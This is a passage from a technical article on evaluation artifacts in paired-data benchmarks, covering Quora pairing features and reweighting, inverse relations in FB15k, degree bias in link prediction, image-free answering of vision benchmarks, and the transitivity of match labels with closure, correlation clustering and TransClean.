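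These differences fit how people built the datasets. For SNLI, crowd workers read a description of a scene and wrote one sentence that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither. Some workers reused the same sentence for many scenes. A reusable sentence has to be quite general, such as "There are people here", and a general sentence often follows from the description. In SNLI, the more often a second sentence occurs, the more likely its label is entailment.

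Quora's original sampling method produced far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so the company added non-duplicate pairs, some of them "related questions" on similar topics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pattern arose because each added question occurs only a few times.

Suppose the original method finds four versions of a question and pairs each with the other three. This gives six duplicate pairs, and the two questions in each pair share two partners. Someone then adds a negative example by pairing one of the four with a related question that occurs nowhere else. The new pair has no shared partners, and one of its questions has a frequency of one. A classifier could use either difference to separate this pair from the other six without reading the questions.

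The data seem to contain many such isolated questions. *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (2019) reports 537,933 different questions in the 404,290 labelled pairs, of which only 111,780 occur in more than one pair. The two questions in a pair can share a partner only if both occur at least twice, and by these counts fewer than half the pairs meet that condition.

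The explanation remains a hypothesis, because Quora did not publish its full procedure. Zhang and colleagues offer no explanation for the ByteDance headlines.

Shared partners could also indicate duplicates for a reason unrelated to the added negatives. If Quora's software proposed pairs of questions with similar wording, several versions of one question would tend to be paired with each other. Features computed only from the pairings would then contain indirect information about the text, because the software had used the text to choose the pairs.

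### What a text model learns from biased pairs

These experiments show how much someone could gain by using the pairing pattern deliberately. An ordinary text classifier doesn't receive the pairing features, but it might learn the pattern anyway. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in a Siamese LSTM, which runs both questions through the same network and compares the results. After training it on Quora pairs, they paired every distinct question from the training set with itself.

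This gave 517,970 pairs of identical questions, so every pair was a duplicate. A model that compares meaning should give them all nearly the same high score, but this one gave lower scores to pairs whose question occurs only once in the dataset. It labelled about one in ten pairs as non-duplicates.

The network could learn this because its final layers receive the numerical summaries of both questions as well as a comparison of the two. They can therefore use the content of each question, not only its similarity to the other. If questions that occur once are mostly in non-duplicate pairs, the network can learn to associate their wording with "not a duplicate".

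The scores could also be lower because the training data contained few or no identical pairs, and models can behave oddly on inputs unlike those they trained on. Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, ran a similar test with BERT, which rejected 2.4% of identical Quora pairs. When they added identical pairs to the training data, it accepted them all. A lack of identical pairs in training could explain why a model makes mistakes on identical questions, but not why the LSTM gave lower scores to questions with a frequency of one.

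However, rare questions might be longer or contain more misspellings and unusual names, which could be harder for the LSTM because it used fixed word vectors and cut off every question after 35 words. The network also trained more often on questions that occur in many pairs, whatever their labels. Either difference could make the network less confident about rare questions even if the labels were unbiased.

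A difference in length is a less likely explanation. *On Length Divergence Bias in Textual Matching Models* (2021) found that models tend to reject pairs whose sentences differ greatly in length. Identical questions have the same length, so this tendency should raise their scores.

BERT accepted every identical pair after training on the Microsoft corpus, where most sentences occur only once. So rarity alone does not make a model reject a sentence paired with itself. But unlike Quora, that corpus has labels almost unrelated to the pairing features, and its sentence pairs share many words, so training exposes a model to near-identical sentences.

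A better test would change how the questions are paired without changing the questions themselves. Zhang and colleagues came close to this by giving the training pairs different weights.

### Deriving the weights

Their method starts from an imagined pool of candidate pairs, each with a text x, a label y (1 for duplicates, 0 for non-duplicates) and pairing features l. For each candidate, the person building the dataset intends to pick either a duplicate (s = 1) or a non-duplicate (s = 0). The pair enters the dataset only if its label matches that intention (s = y).

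The method needs two assumptions about the pool:

- P(Y | L) = P(Y). The pairing features are unrelated to the label.
- P(S | X, Y, L) = P(S | L). For pairs with the same pairing features, the intention does not depend on the text or the label.

Let p be the share of duplicates in the pool, and let g stand for P(S=1 | l), the chance that the builder wants a duplicate when the features are l. A duplicate with those features then enters the dataset with probability g, and a non-duplicate with probability 1 − g. If q is the share of duplicates among the pairs in the dataset with features l, it follows that

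q = pg / [pg + (1 − p)(1 − g)].

We can estimate q from the dataset. Solving for g gives

g = (1 − p)q / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)].

Each pair gets the weight 1/P(S=y | l), which is 1/g for a duplicate and 1/(1 − g) for a non-duplicate. Pollsters weight responses in the same way. If members of a group had a one-in-five chance of being sampled, each one in the sample should count five times.

Suppose the pool contains 2,000 pairs, half of them duplicates, and the only pairing feature is whether the two questions in a pair share a partner. The builder intends to pick a duplicate 80% of the time when they share one and 20% of the time when they don't.

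| Kind of pair | In the pool | Chance of entering | In the dataset | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate, shared partner | 500 | 80% | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Non-duplicate, shared partner | 500 | 20% | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Duplicate, no shared partner | 500 | 20% | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Non-duplicate, no shared partner | 500 | 80% | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |

A researcher who has only the dataset sees that 80% of the pairs with a shared partner are duplicates. With p = ½, the formula gives g = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, which is the builder's actual rate. Predicting "duplicate" whenever a pair has a shared partner is right for 800 of the 1,000 pairs in the dataset. After weighting, it is right half the time, as it would be in the pool.

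The weights can also change which text classifier scores higher. A classifier that is right on 95% of the pairs that follow the pattern and 60% of those that go against it could score 88% without weights and 77.5% with them. A second classifier that is right on 85% of each kind would score 85% both times, so the weights would move it from second place to first.

The share of duplicates in the pool has to come from outside the dataset. If it were one fifth instead of one half, the same observed 80% would imply that g is 94%. Zhang and colleagues chose a share that kept the ratio of total duplicate weight to total non-duplicate weight unchanged.

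They also prove that the weighted average of any error measure over the dataset equals its plain average over the pool, up to a constant factor, if both assumptions hold, the probabilities are known, and every kind of pair has some chance of entering the dataset.

### What reweighting did to the Quora scores

On the real Quora data, Zhang and colleagues used random forests to estimate q from the three pairing features. They then trained the Siamese LSTM ten times with the weights and ten times without them, and scored both versions in both ways.

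| Method | Ordinary test accuracy | Weighted test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 50.00% | 51.62% |
| Three pairing features | 79.63% | 54.40% |
| LSTM, ordinary training | 83.97% | 78.76% |
| LSTM, weighted training | 82.90% | 80.11% |

The pairing features and the ordinary LSTM scored four points apart on the ordinary test. Under the weighted test, the pairing features lost 25 points and the LSTM lost only five, so their original scores must have come from different sources. The pairing alone is enough to score about 80% on the ordinary test, yet the LSTM seems to get only around five points from the pattern. This estimate is rough because it depends on the weights being right, but it is evidence against the idea that text models merely rediscover the graph.

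Weighted training improved the weighted score, which is unsurprising because the test used the same kind of weights. Tests on data without Quora's pairing pattern are better evidence:

| Test data | LSTM, ordinary training | LSTM, weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| Identical Quora questions | 89.46% | 92.62% |
| Microsoft corpus | 51.94% | 56.77% |
| SICK, similarity | 64.95% | 66.05% |

The weighted model did better on all three, and its scores for identical questions depended less on how often those questions appeared. The questions were the same for both models, so rare wording can't by itself explain the change. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that the pairing pattern had influenced the LSTM.

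The improvement in general ability is less certain, because a model that answered "duplicate" more often would improve on two of the three tests. All the identical pairs are duplicates, and so are about two thirds of the pairs in the Microsoft corpus. On the Microsoft corpus, even the weighted model did worse than always answering "duplicate". SICK is the fairest of the three tests because it has roughly equal numbers of the two labels, and the gain there was only 1.1 points.

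#### Extreme weights and untestable assumptions

The average weight was 1, but individual weights ranged from 0.51 to 4,953.17. If the heaviest pair were in a test set of 10,000 pairs, it would account for about a third of the total score. During training, that pair would appear almost 5,000 times as often as an average pair.

Such a weight arises when the estimated chance of entering the dataset is close to zero. The range implies that this estimate was about one in 10,000 or less for the heaviest pair. If the true chance were twice the estimate, the weight should be half as large, and a random forest can hardly estimate such a small probability to within a factor of two. According to Zhang and colleagues, such errors are why pairing features still scored 54.40% on the weighted test, nearly three points above always guessing the most common label.

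The assumptions are a deeper problem because the dataset can't confirm them. The first would fail if frequently asked questions really do have more duplicates. The second seems doubtful because Quora says it looked for negative examples among questions on similar topics, so its choice depended on the text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how far the assumptions hold for Quora. They suggest that dataset builders describe their sampling in more detail and perhaps publish official weights.

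### Inverse facts in FB15k

Structure has inflated scores outside text matching too. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Beethoven, profession, composer). In link prediction, a program receives an incomplete triple, such as (Beethoven, profession, ?), and ranks all possible answers. For years, researchers tested their programs on FB15k, a set of about 592,000 triples from the knowledge graph Freebase. Most programs were embedding models, which represent each entity and relation as a list of numbers and learn to predict facts from those numbers.

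Many FB15k relations come in inverse pairs. If the training set says that a film has a certain director, the test set may ask which film that person directed. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, wrote a simple program to find out how much this was worth:

1. For every two relations, count how often a fact with the first relation occurs together with the reversed fact with the second.
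2. Treat the relations as inverses if this happens often enough. The threshold was 99% minus the share of triples held out for validation and testing, or about 81% for FB15k.
3. To answer a test query, look for the reversed fact in the data outside the test set and put the matching answer first. If there is no match, give the right answer a random rank.

The program ranked the right answer first for 65.8% of FB15k queries. Dettmers and colleagues' own neural network did so for 55.8%, and only one of the five other learned models in their comparison scored higher than the program, at 69.2%. The learned models were better at placing the right answer among the first ten, doing so for between 82% and 86% of queries. The program scored 66.0% on this measure because it could not suggest any answers when there was no inverse.

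Other researchers had already built FB15k-237, a version that keeps only one relation from each inverse pair. On that version, the program's rate of correct first answers fell to 0.7% and the neural network's to 23.7%.

Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, found that the flaw had also distorted comparisons between learned models. On FB15k, ComplEx, a newer embedding model, ranked the correct answer in its top ten 83.2% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the older TransE. On FB15k-237, ComplEx fell behind, with 42.3% to TransE's 47.5%. Much of the apparent progress since TransE had come from better use of inverse relations.

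Akrami and colleagues also explain why this skill had no practical value. Adding a fact to Freebase also added the reversed fact, so nobody would ever have one and need to predict the other.

The inverse rule is more like the override than like a pairing feature, because it derives an unknown fact from a known one and is usually correct.

Reversed links remain common in newer data. Cattaneo, Bonner and colleagues (2025) found in *The role of graph topology* that 36% of the links in OpenBioLink, a biomedical knowledge graph, have a link with a different relation running the other way. The figure for FB15k-237 is 22%. A reversed link reveals the answer only if one relation reliably implies the other, so not all of these links are leaks. The inverse program got only 0.7% on FB15k-237, despite the 22% figure.

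### Predicting links from popularity

Research on networks in general offers a closer match to pairing features. The task there is to tell real links from pairs of unconnected nodes. In *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 26 methods on 90 networks. One method, which scored each pair just by multiplying the two nodes' numbers of links, came 13th. Its average AUC, the chance that a method ranks a real link above an unconnected pair, was 0.83.

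The cause was the choice of negative examples, as Zhang and colleagues suspected for Quora. If we pick a real link at random, a node with ten links is ten times as likely to be in it as a node with one. The standard test picks negative pairs by drawing nodes at random, so a node with many links is no more likely to appear in them than any other. A method that knows only how many links each node has can therefore do better than chance at telling real links from negative pairs.

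Aiyappa and colleagues calculate the AUC that popularity alone gives in networks where the logarithm of the number of links per node is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Their formula simplifies to AUC = Φ(σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC is 0.84 if σ is 1 and 0.98 if σ is 2.

When the negative pairs were then drawn so that popular nodes were as common among them as among the real links, the popularity method fell to last place, with a score of 0.54. One neural network rose from 14th to second. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026) reports a similar drop on its own set of networks, from 0.77 to 0.51. A method based on shared neighbours fell only from 0.92 to 0.85, so shared neighbours contained information beyond popularity.

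#### Drugs and their targets

Drug research has a similar problem. *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* (Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri, 2026) tested baselines that use only the share of an item's training pairs that are positive. If a drug binds nine of the ten proteins in its training pairs, the drug baseline scores it 0.9 for every other protein, without using any information about that protein.

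Such baselines did about as well as a leading model at predicting which drugs bind which proteins. Ahmadian and colleagues then built test sets in which each drug and each protein had roughly as many positive pairs as negative ones. On these sets, the baselines scored close to chance, and the leading model's score fell towards theirs. The drop was smaller for combinations of cancer drugs, where the data were already more balanced.

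These baselines use labels and pairing features do not, but both ignore the content of the items. Balancing the test set has the same purpose as Zhang and colleagues' weights. It prevents one pair from counting thousands of times, but it leaves some pairs out.

A baseline that scores well may still be using useful information. Some proteins really do bind many drugs, which is why Ahmadian and colleagues recommend using balanced tests alongside ordinary ones. A drug's popularity is misleading when it reflects how much attention researchers have paid to the drug rather than what the drug does.

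### Withholding the question or the picture

Researchers have recently run similar checks on tests for large AI models, usually by withholding part of each question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a classifier that saw only the answer options chose the right one 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning where guessing would give 10%. It scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, which asks about images and also has ten options per question.

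In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed only the images from six benchmarks. Four leading models of late 2025 kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average across the six. This ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it includes correct guesses. If a model scores 60% with images and 45% without them on questions with four options, it keeps 75% of its accuracy but only 57% of its lead over chance.

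Their other result does not depend on this ratio. They trained a small text-only language model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the leading models, which were given the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

A model can answer a question about an image without seeing it, either because it knows a lot about the world or because it has learned patterns in the dataset. Only the second is comparable to selection bias. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* by testing the same language model before and after it trains on part of the benchmark. They divide the test questions into five parts, train the model on the text and answers of four, and score it on the fifth, repeating this until they have scored it on every part.

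| Benchmark | Before training, no images | After training, no images |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7% | 42.7% |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% |
| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate their questions from templates, which create patterns that a model can learn. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 cases that include them. MMMU seems to have few such patterns, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably by using knowledge it already had.

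Brown and colleagues also found that a video model learns these patterns during ordinary training, much as the LSTM appears to have done on Quora. After training on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates, the model improved by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 points without them. Someone who saw only the first figure would probably think the model had become much better at understanding video.

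Designers can reduce the problem but may not get rid of it. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about brain scans, balanced the answers and removed question templates that gave too much away. The best baseline without images still scored 49.4%, compared with 39.5% for chance. Clinicians who saw the scans averaged 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions, so a model could match them without looking at a scan.

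## Whether the labelled relation is really transitive

The positive rule is valid only if the relation is transitive. Some relations, such as "is the same product as", are transitive by definition. In some datasets, the labels are transitive because of how annotators recorded them. With relations of degree, such as "has a similar meaning to" or "reports the same story as", small differences can add up along a chain until its two ends have little in common.

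### Same product, same restaurant

"Is the same product as" is a form of identity. If one record describes the same product as a second, and the second describes the same product as a third, all three describe the same product. *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (2026) therefore states the positive and negative rules as facts about known duplicates.

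The rules still need a fixed definition of an entity. Pavani and colleagues give the example of Sakura Sushi, a restaurant with branches in Portland and Seattle. The branches are two entities if an entity is a location, but one if it is a brand. Annotators who switch between these definitions can produce labels that break the rules.

Even with a fixed definition, judgements about pairs can fail to be transitive. In the same example, one record has the Portland address, another has the Seattle address, and a third has only the restaurant's name. A classifier scores the third record 0.91 for a match with Portland and 0.88 for a match with Seattle, because nothing in it contradicts either. Closure then merges the two branches, although the classifier never compared them directly. The classifier is in effect judging whether records are compatible, and compatibility is not transitive, even though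 identity is. A vague headline can connect two stories in the same way.

### Group numbers instead of pair judgements

*News Headline Grouping as a Challenging NLU Task* (Laban, Bandarkar and Hearst, 2021) presents the HeadLine Grouping Dataset, in which two headlines match if they describe the same event. The headlines come from ten timelines of English-language news on subjects such as the Equifax data breach and Ireland's abortion vote.

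The annotators read each timeline in date order and gave every headline a number, either a new one or one they had already used for the same event. Two headlines match if they have the same number. This relation is transitive, so an annotator could not record that A matches B and B matches C but A does not match C. Numbering headlines instead of judging pairs also saved a lot of work, because the largest timeline has 273 headlines but more than 37,000 pairs.

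Annotators put headlines that were too vague to describe an event, such as "Waste not, want not", into groups of their own. This removed the headlines most likely to connect unrelated stories.

Five people annotated each timeline, and combining their answers could have broken transitivity again. Suppose two annotators group A with B and leave C apart, two group B with C and leave A apart, and the fifth puts all three together. A–B and B–C each get three of the five votes but A–C gets only one, so the majority labels are not transitive even though each annotator's labels are.

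Laban and colleagues drew an edge between two headlines when at least three annotators had grouped them together. They then used the Louvain method, which looks for groups with more edges inside them than chance would produce. If A, B and C had no other edges, it would put all three in one group. A–C would then count as a match, although four of the five annotators had kept those headlines apart.

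The annotation tool in *EventFull* (2024) makes labels consistent in a different way. Annotators select the expressions in a text that refer to the same event, and each selection becomes a cluster. If they put one expression into two clusters, the tool prompts them to resolve the conflict.

With labels like these, the positive rule always holds in the dataset. A contestant can conclude that the override will score well, but not that a reader who compared A with C directly would call them a match. The rule's 99.9% success rate on the fake-news training data is ambiguous in the same way, because ByteDance's annotation method is unknown.

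### What the 26.4% figure measures

Laban and colleagues also tested whether the predictions of their best classifier were transitive. This classifier, a version of the language model Electra, received two headlines and the number of days between them. On the two development timelines, which they had kept out of training, its F-measure was 0.753, compared with 0.884 for a human annotator.

They trained the model six times and had it predict a label for every pair of development headlines. They then looked at triplets of headlines in which it had predicted at least two matches, so the positive rule required the third pair to match as well. The model predicted the third match in 16,033 of these 60,660 triplets, or 26.4%.

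The labels in this dataset are transitive by construction, so each of the other 44,627 triplets must contain at least one wrong prediction. The figure therefore reflects the model's mistakes and is not evidence that the positive rule fails when the known labels are correct.

There are probably far fewer wrong predictions than broken triplets. If a model misses only one match in a group of 20 headlines that all match each other, that mistake breaks 18 triplets, one for each of the other headlines.

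The 26.4% also counts triplets rather than chains. A triplet with three predicted matches contains three chains of two matches, and the model agrees with the rule on all of them. A triplet with two predicted matches contains only one chain. The share of chains on which the model agrees with the rule is

3 × 16,033 / (3 × 16,033 + 44,627) = 52%.

This is still poor, but it is twice the reported figure and the better number to compare with a success rate for the rule.

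Consistent predictions can also be wrong. The two development timelines contain 535 true matches, which can form at most about 5,500 triplets in which all three pairs match. If 16,033 is the average number of consistent triplets for one training run, at least about two thirds of them must include a false match.

The model wasn't fully symmetric either. Swapping the two headlines changed its prediction for 6.3% of the pairs, and averaging its outputs for both orders raised the F-measure by about 0.01.

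Laban and colleagues first say that transitivity should trivially hold for headline groups, but after the test they call it a strong assumption. A group can contain tighter and looser subgroups, and they suspect that people who judged pairs separately would not always give transitive answers. They therefore do not expect any model to reach 100%.

Their own data partly support this doubt. In a sample of 200 matching pairs, only 30% were exact paraphrases, while 37% differed in detail and 26% in focus. One matching pair is "Astronauts to Get Thanksgiving Feast in Space" and "A Brief History of Thanksgiving Turkey in Space". Another reader could easily have put those two headlines in different groups.

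### Drift along a chain

An invented chain of five headlines shows how transitivity can fail without any mistake in the labels:

1. "City's last cinema to close in March"
2. "Last cinema to close after owner sells city-centre buildings"
3. "Cinema owner sells city-centre buildings to hotel group"
4. "Hotel group buys city-centre buildings as it expands nationwide"
5. "Hotel group to open in ten more cities"

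A reader could reasonably say that each headline reports the same story as the next. The first two are about the closure, the second and third about the sale, the third and fourth about the purchase, and the last two about the expansion. But applying the positive rule to these four labels adds six more matches, including one between the first headline, about a cinema closing, and the fifth, about hotels opening elsewhere.

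A simple model shows how quickly transitivity can fail as chains of matches get longer. Suppose each headline has a position on a line, and people call two headlines the same story if they are at most one unit apart. If the headlines are spread evenly along the line and A and C both match B, then A matches C 75% of the time. The two ends of a randomly chosen chain of matches match each other 67% of the time with three links, 60% with four, and about 41% with ten.

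The same relation can look perfectly transitive on other data. The positive rule never fails if the reports on each story form a group less than one unit wide and the groups are more than one unit apart. News reports often cluster around separate events, so "same story" may be nearly transitive in many collections. The rule is more likely to fail on long-running stories, where each report adds something to the last.

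### When people judge the pairs separately

In *Cross-document Event Identity via Dense Annotation*, Pratapa, Liu and colleagues (2021) collected human judgements without forcing them to be transitive. They used 176 articles from the news site Wikinews, covering 55 stories about disasters and accidents. Crowd workers compared articles about the same story two at a time.

Three workers looked for pairs of expressions, one from each article, that referred to the same event, such as "the crash" and "the accident". A link entered the dataset if most workers had marked it. If only one had, an adjudicator decided. This produced 4,282 links, and Pratapa and colleagues did not add the further links that transitivity would imply.

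An expert then reviewed 18 pairs of articles from the test set, including cases where A was linked to B and B to C, but A was not linked to C. The expert judged that 149 of the 173 missing links from A to C (86%) should have been there, so the workers had usually missed a match that the positive rule would have labelled correctly.

The other 24 cases may come from wrong links between A and B or between B and C, rather than from failures of transitivity. The expert found that 14 of the 563 existing links in the sample were wrong.

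These figures leave out the cases where all three links were present, so they do not give an overall success rate for the rule. But they point to a problem with scoring. If an annotator overlooks a match and the dataset records a non-match, a correct override is marked wrong.

Transitivity fails in some of the data. One article mentions smaller aftershocks with magnitudes between 5.2 and 5.7, another mentions an aftershock of magnitude 7.1, and a third mentions as many as 60 aftershocks over at least a week. The first two expressions each partly refer to the same thing as the third, but they don't overlap with each other.

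Pratapa and colleagues call this partial identity. To identify it, they asked workers whether the linked events overlapped in time, place and participants, and whether one included the other. About 32% of the links were candidates for partial identity.

Some of these links resemble the chain of headlines. Reports of a cholera outbreak in Haiti first gave about 200 deaths and 2,600 people ill, then higher numbers, and later 292 deaths and 4,000 ill. They describe different stages of the same outbreak. Whether they match depends on whether the label refers to the whole outbreak or to the situation on a particular day.

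Partial identity is also harder to label. All three workers agreed on 31% of the links with full identity, but on only 13% of those with partial identity. The premises of the positive rule are therefore least reliable where the rule is most doubtful.

### Language models' answers to "same or different?"

Pauk and Pacheco counted violations of transitivity when language models judged whether two expressions in a text referred to the same thing. They tried five ways of getting an answer and a confidence score from the models. The texts came from OntoNotes, a collection covering several kinds of text, and GENIA, a biomedical collection. The table shows the results before they enforced the positive rule.

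| Method | OntoNotes, F-measure | OntoNotes, violations | GENIA, F-measure | GENIA, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false question | 0.815 | 15,212 | 0.799 | 29,808 |
| Several sampled answers | 0.834 | 15,086 | 0.747 | 48,570 |
| Multiple-choice question | 0.801 | 24,928 | 0.721 | 72,303 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.506 | 25,872 | 0.599 | 123,272 |
| Probability of generating the text | 0.397 | 47,794 | 0.357 | 364,712 |

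On both collections, a method with a higher F-measure always has fewer violations. This makes sense because referring to the same thing is transitive by definition, so each violation involves at least one mistake.

Pauk and Pacheco do not report how many chains the models could have broken, so the counts can't be turned into rates. A method that answers "same" more often creates more chains and can have more violations for that reason alone. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the counts are also weak evidence about the larger models now in use.

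Other studies measure transitivity when language models rank texts by quality. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports violations in 0.8% to 4.1% of cases for four models that judged summaries. These rates are for the relation "is better than", and they don't imply that violations are also rare for "is the same as".

Ties between texts are a closer parallel. *TrustJudge* (2025) calls it inconsistent when a model judges A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefers A to C or C to A. This can happen without any mistake, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

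### How one wrong label spreads

Even when the relation is transitive, a long chain needs very reliable labels. If each label is right with probability p, independently of the others, all k labels in a chain are right with probability p^k.

| Reliability of each label | 2 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
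| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

Errors are often correlated, because one vague headline can cause several wrong labels. For the same overall error rate, the share of chains with no errors is then higher than p^k, but the errors are concentrated in particular parts of the graph.

Closure multiplies that damage. In the earlier example, one false match joins a story of 20 headlines to a story of 30. If 19 correct matches connect the headlines in the first story and 29 connect those in the second, 48 of the 49 labels are right, or 98%.

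Closure produces 190 correct matches within the first story and 435 within the second. It also produces 20 × 30 = 600 false matches between the stories. 625 of the 1,225 matches are therefore correct, so one wrong label in 49 has cut precision to 51%.

When there are many groups, the damage from false matches can grow suddenly. If false matches connect groups of similar size at random, random graph theory predicts a threshold at an average of one false match per group, counting each match once for each of the two groups it connects. Merged clusters stay small below this threshold, but above it a single cluster absorbs a large share of all the groups.

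De Meer Pardo, Braschler and colleagues (2025) report results in *TransClean* that fit this prediction. They matched about 174,000 artificial company records, describing roughly 40,000 companies, with two classifiers, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and CLER (a system designed for matching records).

DistilBERT and CLER had similar F-measures on the pairs they compared directly, at 81.54% and 86.61%. When De Meer Pardo and colleagues added the matches implied by closure, DistilBERT's score fell to 0.04%, while CLER's rose to 87.17%.

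The difference comes from the number of false matches. The published precision and recall imply that DistilBERT made roughly 34,000 and CLER about 5,000. That is about 1.7 false matches per company for DistilBERT, well above the threshold, and 0.25 for CLER, well below it. DistilBERT's precision after closure was 0.02%, which implies roughly a billion matches. A single cluster of about 45,000 records would produce that many.

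### Correlation clustering

Closure accepts every match and ignores any evidence against it. Correlation clustering instead looks for the grouping that conflicts least with all the labels, both matches and non-matches. *Crowdsourced correlation clustering with relative distance comparisons* (2017) gives the quantity to minimise:

cost = Σ over matches of w(u,v) × [u and v are in different clusters] + Σ over non-matches of w(u,v) × [u and v are in the same cluster].

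Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if false. The weight w(u,v) measures our confidence in the label of the pair u–v. We don't have to choose the number of clusters in advance.

Take the three garlic headlines, A, B and C, and the two cinema headlines, D and E. Suppose the known matches are A–B, B–C, A–C and D–E, plus a mistaken match, B–E. The known non-matches are A–D and C–E. If every label has a weight of 1, some of the possible groupings have these costs:

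| Grouping | Labels it contradicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} and {D, E} | B–E | 1 |
| {A, B, C, D, E} | A–D, C–E | 2 |
| {A, B, C, E} and {D} | D–E, C–E | 2 |
| {A, C} and {B, D, E} | A–B, B–C | 2 |

The correct grouping has the lowest cost, and no other grouping does as well. Closure would have chosen the second row.

The method needs evidence against the false match. Without the two non-matches, putting all five headlines together would contradict no labels, so its penalty would be 0. The method also needs sensible weights. If B–E had a weight of 3 because someone was very confident in the wrong answer, the correct grouping would have a penalty of 3, while the other three groupings would still have a penalty of 2.

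If a classifier gives two items probability p of matching, we can label the pair with the more likely answer and set the weight to |ln(p/(1 − p))|. The grouping that contradicts the smallest total weight of labels is then the most probable one under the independence assumption, as in the earlier calculation with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 40%.

If the labels don't conflict, correlation clustering gives the same clusters as closure. *Four Algorithms for Correlation Clustering* (2022) notes that we can then delete the non-matches and take the connected parts that remain. If the labels do conflict, finding the best grouping is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every large case quickly, so programs use approximations. *Semantic Data Processing with Holistic Data Understanding* (2026), for instance, uses suggestions from a language model to adjust the weights, then improves the clusters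 by local search.

Correlation clustering can correct mistakes, but it can't make a relation of degree transitive. In the chain from the closing cinema to the new hotels, suppose people judge that neighbouring headlines match and all other pairs don't. All these judgements may be reasonable, yet any grouping contradicts at least two of them. Several groupings contradict exactly two, such as {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} and {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, while putting all five headlines together contradicts six.

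### Using contradictions to find false matches

TransClean, a method from De Meer Pardo and colleagues, uses broken transitivity to detect likely false matches without needing true labels. It builds clusters from a classifier's predicted matches, then runs the classifier on pairs within each cluster that it has not yet matched directly. If the classifier rejects many of these implied matches, the cluster probably contains a false match.

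The method has three stages:

1. It starts with the clusters that have the most rejected implied matches. From each, it selects the smallest set of matches whose removal would split the cluster, along with matches on the shortest paths between rejected pairs. A person or a language model labels the selected matches. TransClean removes the false ones and trains the classifier further on the new labels. It also splits clusters in which rejections outnumber acceptances, without checking every match it removes. In the experiments, it did this five times.
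2. It continues to split such clusters, then has someone label every match in any cluster that still contains a rejected pair.
3. It reconsiders the matches it removed without a label. It restores a match if the classifier accepts all the implied matches that would result, and uses any remaining labelling budget to check doubtful cases.

For the company records, CLER predicted 213,000 matches, which implied another 69,000 by transitivity. The classifier accepted only 20,500 (30%) of these. But adding all 69,000 raised recall from 77.8% to 86.9%, while precision fell from 97.7% to 87.5%. Many of the pairs the classifier rejected must therefore have been real matches, so a contradiction between its predictions is a reason to check a cluster but doesn't prove that the cluster contains a false match.

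The table gives F-measures for the runs that used correct labels for the selected matches. The second column covers only the pairs the classifier compared directly, while the last two columns include implied matches.

| Records and classifier | Direct comparisons | After closure | After TransClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, DistilBERT | 81.54% | 0.04% | 69.47% |
| Companies, CLER | 86.61% | 87.17% | 92.22% |
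| Songs, DistilBERT | 96.67% | 91.93% | 98.14% |
| Web-shop products, DistilBERT | 44.80% | 2.22% | 64.45% |
| Monitors, DistilBERT | 28.69% | 38.16% | 41.40% |
| Cameras, DistilBERT | 4.75% | 11.83% | 12.16% |
| Cameras, CLER | 1.65% | 2.21% | 2.22% |

De Meer Pardo and colleagues report an average gain of 24.42 points over closure. That figure matches the average of the first six rows, and including the last row lowers it to 20.9. Most of the average gain comes from the two runs in which closure had almost destroyed the result, and the median gain is about five points.

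The repairs also removed true matches. For the company records, where the method was allowed 10,000 labels, it removed 96% of the false matches and 36% of the true ones with DistilBERT, but 78% of the false matches and under 2% of the true ones with CLER. The "manual" labels came from the answer key, so the experiment did not include human mistakes. When a small language model supplied the labels instead, the final scores for companies were a few points lower, but DistilBERT's score for cameras fell to 0.6%, far below its score after plain closure.

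Pavani and colleagues use contradictions to decide whether to merge clusters. Their method, verified merge, first assigns each record to the cluster of its best match. If a match connects two clusters, the method selects up to three typical records from each and compares every selected record in one with every selected record in the other, and a single rejection blocks the merge. For Sakura Sushi, this forces the missing comparison between the Portland and Seattle records.

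On their set of geographical settlements, verified merge had an F-measure of 0.972 and closure had 0.771. On the publication records in Cora, verified merge scored 0.876, slightly below closure's 0.885. Verified merge could not make up for a poor classifier. On one set of song records, it scored 0.277 and closure scored zero, while the cautious grouping without any merging scored 0.540.

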